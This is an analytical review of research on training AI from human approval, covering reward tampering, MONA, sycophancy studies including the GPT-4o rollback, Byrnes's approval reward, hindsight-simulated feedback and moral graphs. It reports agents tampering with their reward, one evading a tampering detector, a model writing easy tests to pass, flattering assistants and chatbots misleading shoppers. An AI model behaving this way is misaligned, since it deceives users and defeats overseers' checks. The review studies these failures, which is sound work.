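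| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separately sampled action | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably the rate of accidental tampering. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 18 per cent to the same 6 per cent. Most of the improvement came from training myopically on approval, before any decoupling. The agent trained on approval of its own actions pushed blocks it came across but didn't look for them. The agent with the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, which often escaped detection.

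The approval in this experiment came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, not from people, so the results show what happens when approval is accurate but the record of it is not secure. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent didn't take, which Uesato and colleagues note may be harder because she has to imagine their consequences. The evidence on imagined reactions suggests that she would often imagine them wrongly.

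The proof also assumes that tampering raises the score of every action equally. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the agent asks about pressing the button. Then working averages 1 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns to press even with decoupling. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and accept that they probably exist in many real settings. Persuasion can work this way, since an answer that convinces a rater that confident answers are good will improve her opinion of later confident answers but not of hesitant ones.

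Later work has kept the myopic part of the method. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains an agent on the reward for each step together with an overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be later. The training gives a step no credit for the rewards that later steps receive. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model for passing its own tests, so it learned to write easy ones. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the model did not learn to write easy ones.

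MONA is designed to stop multi-step strategies that an overseer might not recognise. It can't stop a single answer from misleading her, and *MONA* acknowledges that very long or consequential single steps are also hard to evaluate. Neither method helps her better understand what she is judging.

### Answers that please

Researchers call a system sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found this behaviour in five AI assistants. When they told one assistant, Claude 1.3, that they doubted its answer, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. They also found that, in the comparisons developers use for training, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred.

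These early assistants are now obsolete, but sycophancy persisted in later ones. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a reward signal based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

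OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Asking more users whether they liked the answers could not have exposed the sycophancy, because answers that win approval by flattery also score well when approval is what's measured.

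Users who click thumbs-up don't have to imagine anyone else's position. Their approval can still fail to reflect what they value, because when a response flatters them, they rate it while enjoying the compliment. Adam Smith observed that people take little pleasure in praise they know to be mistaken, but a flattered user may not know that the praise is mistaken.

Later measurements show that "sycophancy" covers different kinds of behaviour. In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models mathematical and medical questions and then challenged their answers. They counted 58 per cent of cases as sycophantic, but this included the 44 per cent in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. The model abandoned a right answer in only 15 per cent of cases. The 15 per cent figure is a better measure of harm, although a model that changes its answer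 whenever someone objects is unreliable even when the objection is correct.

Personal advice is harder to assess because there is often no correct answer to compare it with. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by describing moral conflicts to models from each side in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both sides that they were in the right. A model's approval in those cases is no evidence of who behaved well.

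In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues then studied how sycophantic answers affect people. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some people received sycophantic answers about an interpersonal conflict and others received less flattering ones. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with the model.

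People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured participants' intentions, not whether they later apologised. But training on these ratings could make the problem worse, because it would reward the answers that made participants less willing to apologise.

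Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with more than 3,000 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants more extreme and more certain in their opinions. Participants saw those chatbots as unbiased, and saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. People who judge a chatbot's fairness by whether it agrees with them are unlikely to notice that it is flattering them.

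### Approval when nobody is watching

People also learn from approval, and some stay honest even when nobody would find out if they lied. To explain this, Byrnes suggests in *Social drives 1* (2025) that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces reward signals in response to other people's feelings. The signals depend on whether a person regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

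The two kinds of signal that concern friends matter most here. With "sympathy reward", a person feels good when people she likes or admires seem happy, and bad when they seem to suffer. With "approval reward", she feels good when they seem to think well of her, and bad when they seem to think badly of her.

Sympathy reward does not always make people kind. Someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can help him, but she can also look away or persuade herself that he is fine. She may give him what she would enjoy herself. On its own, this reward would favour slipping a harmless antidepressant into his drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because she cares what he would think of her.

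Approval reward could work in private because people can receive a reward just by thinking. Byrnes compares this to fear of spiders. People who know a spider is nearby stay uneasy even with their eyes closed, so he infers that the brain extends its response from seeing a spider to thinking about one. Similarly, a person could feel some of the pleasure of approval by imagining that a friend is watching.

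Byrnes connects this to Christiano's proposal with the example of Alex, who greatly admires an honest man, again called Hugh (*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*). Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines how Hugh would react to it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. This makes Alex less inclined to go ahead, though he still may if he has stronger reasons. The same can happen when the admired person could never find out or doesn't exist, since people also admire the dead and cartoon characters.

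In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and the people they admire. If so, reflective endorsement is a less independent check on a person's values than it seems. Someone who wants to want to read more may have learned that desire from friends who read. Her endorsement would then be evidence of whom she admires as well as of what she cares about. This fits Huckleberry Finn, who endorsed the rule that runaway slaves should be turned in, which everyone around him respected.

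Byrnes doubts that future AI systems will have approval reward. Language models learn from human writing, so they show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces. He takes no side on whether this will last as they become more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with fully general human abilities. He expects such an AI to learn mainly from reinforcement, and it would have approval reward only if programmers built it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

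Rewarding good behaviour would not be enough to make a robot behave well when unobserved. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, and would break them when no one could see. A person with approval reward also gets a signal from her own thoughts, so a plan to break a rule secretly can feel bad before she acts on it.

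One commenter described reinforcement learning from human feedback as almost pure approval reward, and added that too much of it causes sycophancy. The claim about sycophancy agrees with OpenAI's account. But by Byrnes's distinction, this training is closer to the button, because it rewards answers that a rater or reward model scores highly. It doesn't directly reward a model for considering what an honest person would think of its plan.

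Other readers asked whether an AI could cheat an internal approver. One reported having done so himself, by replacing the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose. He began to feel proud of selfish acts that had never made him proud before. This is one person's account of his own mind, but it describes a real weakness, since someone who can choose whose approval to imagine can often get approval for what they already want to do. Byrnes replied to the concern about cheating that he had strong doubts of his own and no proof either way. Another reader pointed out that people ignore the preferences of birds, and that a powerful AI might care as little about human approval.

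Another objection is that approval reward explains too much. Byrnes thinks that someone saving for a car is usually motivated by the immediate pride she feels in saving, and not just by the prospect of the car. A critic found this a stretch and couldn't see what the theory predicted that its rivals didn't. Few doubt that approval motivates people to some extent, so the dispute is mostly about how much of their behaviour it explains.

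The same problem arises with private guilt. A commenter on *Social drives 1* observed that people feel guilty even when they are confident that nobody will know. Byrnes answered that someone can believe this and still react as if there were a small chance of discovery. The commenter proposed experiments that varied whether anyone could discover a wrong and whether the wrongdoer could make amends. Byrnes agreed with some of the predictions but doubted that the results would settle much, because he could easily explain either outcome. If the theory fits both outcomes equally well, neither is evidence for it.

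In the discussion of Alex and Hugh, a reader asked what would correct an imagined approver who was wrong about what is good. Real people can object when someone misjudges what they would approve of, but an imagined Hugh approves of whatever Alex thinks he would. Byrnes replied that he was offering a case to learn from and had no plan for building a safe AI.

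## Can feedback be collected so that it tracks reflective endorsement?

Real people, unlike the Hugh Alex imagines, can object when someone gets them wrong. But a rater who judges a response right after reading it may give an opinion she would withdraw the next day. Researchers have tried to get better opinions by changing when they ask people, what they show them first, and what they ask. Such a change might give a rater a more accurate picture of what she is judging, get her to examine her own reaction, or only make the question clearer. A clearer question helps an observer know what her answer is about, but it doesn't bring that answer closer to what she would endorse on reflection.

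### Asking after the consequences

A woman buys a television because a shop's chatbot told her that it has 8K resolution. She would rate the chatbot highly when she pays, but badly when the television arrives and she finds that it doesn't have 8K. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on human feedback goes wrong because of gaps like this between early and later ratings. The early rater has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence her prediction, so training rewards it for raising her expectations.

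They distinguish two ways of estimating how well things will go for her:

foresight value = her expected utility, given what she believes after the conversation

hindsight value = her expected utility, given a separate model of the world

Her beliefs affect both values because they determine what she buys. But a false claim that a television has 8K raises the foresight value, because she expects to get 8K, and lowers the hindsight value, because it leads her to buy the wrong television.

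Letting people suffer the results of bad advice before collecting their ratings would be slow and sometimes unethical. Liang and colleagues instead have a language model simulate what a customer does after getting a chatbot's advice and how it turns out, then show this to the evaluator before the rating. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying as long as the simulating model doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

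They tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and courses. A language model played the customer and the judge, and produced 11,000 comparisons for each task. When they trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while customers' results got worse, until customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and results both improved.

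They then had 200 people use one of two shopping chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned the chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy one. Participants rated the service before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and buyers could then return it. Participants scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that met it.

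| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Result for the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the immediate ratings couldn't have told which chatbot was better. People's immediate ratings of the second chatbot were correlated with their results, but their ratings of the first were not significantly correlated. The same question therefore produced useful evidence about the second chatbot but little or none about the first, because the first had learned in training to win ratings by misleading people.

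The researchers gave participants their requirements, so a participant who returned a television without 8K didn't show that she values sharp pictures. The study shows that hindsight helps people judge whether they have reached a goal, but it doesn't show that hindsight helps them judge whether the goal is worth having.

Hindsight helps the evaluator by giving her a fact she would otherwise have to guess, but she still has to imagine how she would react to living with that fact. This is easy when the fact is about a television but hard when it is about dialysis. A simulating model trained on healthy people's guesses about dialysis might describe years of misery, and an evaluator who read this would mark down a chatbot that truthfully said most patients adapt. The chatbot couldn't exploit the error, but training would still make it too pessimistic.

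### Talking it over first

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) try to improve the reflection instead. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a blue figure gather apples and rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. They judged whether the figure behaved respectfully.

Each participant first commented on a few varied episodes. A language model guessed which features she was relying on, such as whether the figure stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others. She said whether they mattered to her, and if her view had changed she could comment on the episodes again. The system then asked about the episode it was least certain how to classify. It measured uncertainty as

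1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

so an episode with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scored 0.9, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 scored only 0.1. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new episodes.

The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue reached 59 per cent. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and balanced accuracy was 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it.

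Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 of each participant's judgments. These reached only 59 per cent accuracy in the apple study but 79 per cent in the car study, well above the dialogue method, which had used just six examples per person. The dialogue seems most useful when examples are scarce and people disagree. Participants in the apple study disagreed a lot about which features mattered. One relied on a single feature, three relied on seven each, and only one pair used the same set. A network trained on everyone's judgments did no better than guessing. If a company asked its raters which behaviour was more "respectful", they would likewise be judging by different criteria.

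It is less clear that the dialogue made people reflect. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, went back to revise their comments. Blair and colleagues found that the method also helped with people whose opinions stayed the same, and concluded that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. The dialogue also gave the predicting model more text. For most participants, then, it probably brought out views they already had, as a clearer question would. To test whether it produced more considered views, researchers could ask people again a month later and see whether those who had been through the dialogue changed their minds less often.

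Some participants did change their definition of respect after the system suggested new features. They may have realised they had overlooked something they cared about, or they may just have gone along with the suggestion. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) warns that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish preferences a user would have reported on her own from suggestions she merely accepted.

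Suggestions can make agreement weaker evidence even when they help people remember what matters to them. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who care about litter mention it without prompting, as do 10 per cent of people who don't care. Mentioning it then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the system suggests that litter matters, 90 per cent of those who care might agree, but so might 60 per cent of those who don't, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly giving participants different suggestions. If people's definitions followed whatever the system suggested, their agreement would show little about their values.

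### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also have a chatbot interview people, but it asks about values directly. Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. In their example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

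Five hundred Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation, each considered one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters had used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 asked participants what they paid attention to when they made choices of that kind, and summarised each answer on a "values card", which the participant could correct.

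Participants then read stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. The values and arrows form what they call a moral graph. For example, participants thought a parent who moved from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both values aimed at a sense of achievement and curiosity served it better. They did not think either curiosity or a healthy family environment was wiser than the other.

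Klingefjord and colleagues found the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. If some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, support for A over B also counts in favour of D, so a value can win without being the most popular. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had an abortion or considered one, rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

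The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. When participants saw where their own value was in the graph, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. The researchers also ran two discussions with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. Participants in the moral graph study gave higher ratings than those in the Pol.is discussions on every relevant survey question, such as whether they trusted the process.

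Participants in this study judge whether a change of values is an improvement, which is the most direct question about reflective endorsement in any method tested so far. But the person who changes is fictional, and participants may never have held either value, so they have to imagine the change, as Adam Smith's spectator would. The stories, written by GPT-4, were meant to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

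Researchers could test this by giving other participants an equally convincing story about the reverse change. If people approved of both changes, their votes would be evidence of how convincing the stories were. The lack of cycles is reassuring only if GPT-4 often wrote stories in both directions. If it usually favored one direction, the graph may have no cycles because GPT-4's own judgments are consistent.

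When participants picked values that would be wise to apply to their question, they chose 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that question and 38.3 per cent of those written for other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But the cards may also be so agreeable that people would approve of them for any question, which would make approval poor evidence that someone holds the value on a card. The researchers had selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

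A card can leave out something that matters to the person, as the interview they publish in full shows. The participant thought abortion was murder, and GPT-4 gave her a card telling ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card concerned only its interactions with her, and she agreed to it "but only with fellow Christians". The researchers then included her value in the shared graph. Anyone who read only the card would expect her to approve of a meal plan for Ramadan, but she had told the chatbot that she couldn't. The arrows in the graph apply only in stated contexts, but a language model wrote those contexts from the original questions, not from objections like hers.

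Klingefjord and two colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues, a group that included all three, still described such approaches as mostly theoretical.

### Who shapes the later standpoint?

A man who wants to read more books starts using a video app. Two years later he has lost interest in books and is glad of it. If the app's developer then asks him whether the app has been good for him, he will say yes.

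Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably change what people want, so developers should control how they do it. They treat a person's preferences as part of the situation that the system affects, along with her beliefs and the outside world. Preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values. The system should try to improve her wellbeing, but only in ways that satisfy certain constraints. One constraint, which they call reflective endorsement, is

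D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is her preferences at the end of it, and D is how dissatisfied she then is with what happened. The developer chooses ε, the most dissatisfaction allowed.

The video app fully satisfies this constraint because it has changed the standpoint from which the man judges it. He is like the person who is grateful to have been brainwashed. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. The system must not worsen factual mistakes that affect what a person wants. It should avoid setting the person's urges against their deeper commitments, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. None of these would clearly stop the app, which may have told the man nothing false and left him free to visit any bookshop.

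The constraint that deals most directly with the problem is a limit on influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between her average preferences with the system and what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The constraint requires that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and the sum of all the Δ(t) ≤ B

where δ and B are limits that someone has to choose.

This could stop the app, but the formula has odd consequences. Suppose a woman's political views would stay at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 without the system, and the system is equally likely to push her to 2 or to 8. Her average is still 5, so Δ is 0, even though the system will move her views by 3 points either way. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step. A tutor who left a pupil half a point fonder of poetry would use up a budget of 20 in 40 steps, even if the pupil had been delighted throughout.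 And δ limits how far a person can be from the baseline, however slowly they get there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

Better formulas could fix these faults, but any limit on the amount of change still applies equally to good and bad changes. A system that helped a compulsive gambler stop would reach the limit just as fast as one that turned someone into a gambler. Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate in cases like addiction, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead. They acknowledge that they have not settled the baseline, the measure of distance or the limits, and that these choices involve value judgments. Preventing a system from shaping the later standpoint therefore depends on numbers that somebody else has chosen.

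Another possible safeguard is to consult the earlier standpoint too. Micah Carroll and colleagues, whose formal model Kanwal and Tran build on, considered a rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in question. This would rule out the video app, since the man who wanted to read would object. Kanwal and Tran point out that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real cases. It might also rule out piano lessons for a child who hates practising but will later be grateful for them.

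Relying on a person's present judgment, as Christiano's approval-directed agent does, protects her from a system that would change her mind later but not from one that misleads her now. Relying on her judgment afterwards does the reverse. Simulated hindsight could protect her from both, because she sees the outcome without living through the events that would change her. For example, while the man still wants to read, a developer could show him a simulation of himself two years later, contented and without books. If he is horrified, that is good evidence of what he values now. He may still be wrong about whether the change would be bad for him, since people often underestimate how well they will adapt.

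### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the limiting case of these proposals. An AI system would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they converge, extrapolating and interpreting them as people wish. Hindsight feedback gives people a little of the extra knowledge, and reflective dialogue gives them a little of the extra thought. Participants in the moral graph judge which changes would make someone wiser, which is a small part of becoming who they wish they were.

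The proposal aims for what people would want if they could imagine and reflect as well as possible. Those improved people are the ones whose approval counts, but they don't exist, so the system can't collect feedback from them and has to predict what they would want from what it knows about actual people. When psychologists tested how well long-term partners predicted each other's opinions, they could find the errors by asking the other partner, but nobody could check a prediction about humanity's improved wishes this way.

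Developers could check a system's predictions about short periods of reflection. For example, they could have it predict what a woman will think about eating meat after a month of reading about it, then ask her once she has done the reading. Armstrong's one-step hypothetical preferences are close to what people could check this way. Good predictions over a month would be some evidence that the system could predict the results of a year's reflection, but much weaker evidence that it could predict the results of a thousand years of reflection.

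Klingefjord and colleagues object that the proposal treats people as black boxes, whose wishes a machine infers by watching and simulating them. This is partly unfair, because the proposal describes a goal, and a system could pursue it by interviewing people. Their point about auditing better supports their preference for explicit values. A participant can find her own card in a moral graph and say it is wrong, but she could hardly challenge a claim about what she would think if she were much wiser.

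The requirement that wishes converge is a sensible precaution, and the moral graph has a similar one. The graph's makers left out conflicts where they found no value that both sides could accept as wiser, which they report for about 4 per cent of cases. Nobody knows how often the wishes of improved people would conflict. Even one person may not have a single extrapolated wish, if what she ends up wanting depends on the order in which she reflects on things.

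### Norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy estimated preferences. A ranking of options doesn't record what someone means by honesty or why she puts it above tact. Some of her values may not be comparable on a single scale. Rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent but includes no standard for which ones are acceptable.

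Idealising her preferences doesn't avoid the last problem. Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, point out that someone has to decide what counts as full information and which choices to exclude as distorted, and that preferences alone can't settle this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

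A norm against claiming that a product has a feature it lacks would have prevented the false claims about 8K televisions. A rater could enforce it by checking the chatbot's claims against the product list, without predicting how anyone would feel about the purchase. People might also agree that a general assistant should help users practise their own religions. The rater with no religion could then approve of the Ramadan meal plan without having to imagine fasting. The participant who felt unable to encourage other faiths could approve of it too, if she accepted the norm for assistants while rejecting it for herself. Their approval, like that of raters who apply detailed guidelines on hate speech, would show almost nothing about their own values, but the company would no longer be relying on it for that.

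This proposal changes only the question raters are asked. The people who negotiate the norms, rather than the raters, now have to imagine and reflect well. Someone may agree that an assistant should always respect its user's wishes without picturing a frightened user who wants help avoiding a doctor. People may also accept a norm because they have little power to refuse it, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they endorse it. Showing negotiators simulated results of a norm before they agree to it could help them picture such cases, but it wouldn't give them more power to refuse.

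Norms also need interpretation. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, an AI system has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Being helpful could reasonably mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without answering. Specifying a role may settle this, since most people would agree that a tutor shouldn't do the exam. Klingefjord and colleagues give another reason to think about roles. They asked which values participants would use themselves, but note that the right values for an AI system in therapy may differ from those of a human therapist.

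The original problem returns in some roles, such as that of a personal assistant, whose job includes finding out what its user wants. If a man asks for videos every evening but once said he wished he read more, the assistant has to decide whether to remind him about his book. People could agree on a norm that it should ask him first, but it would still have to judge whether his answer that evening reflected what he values or only how tired he was.
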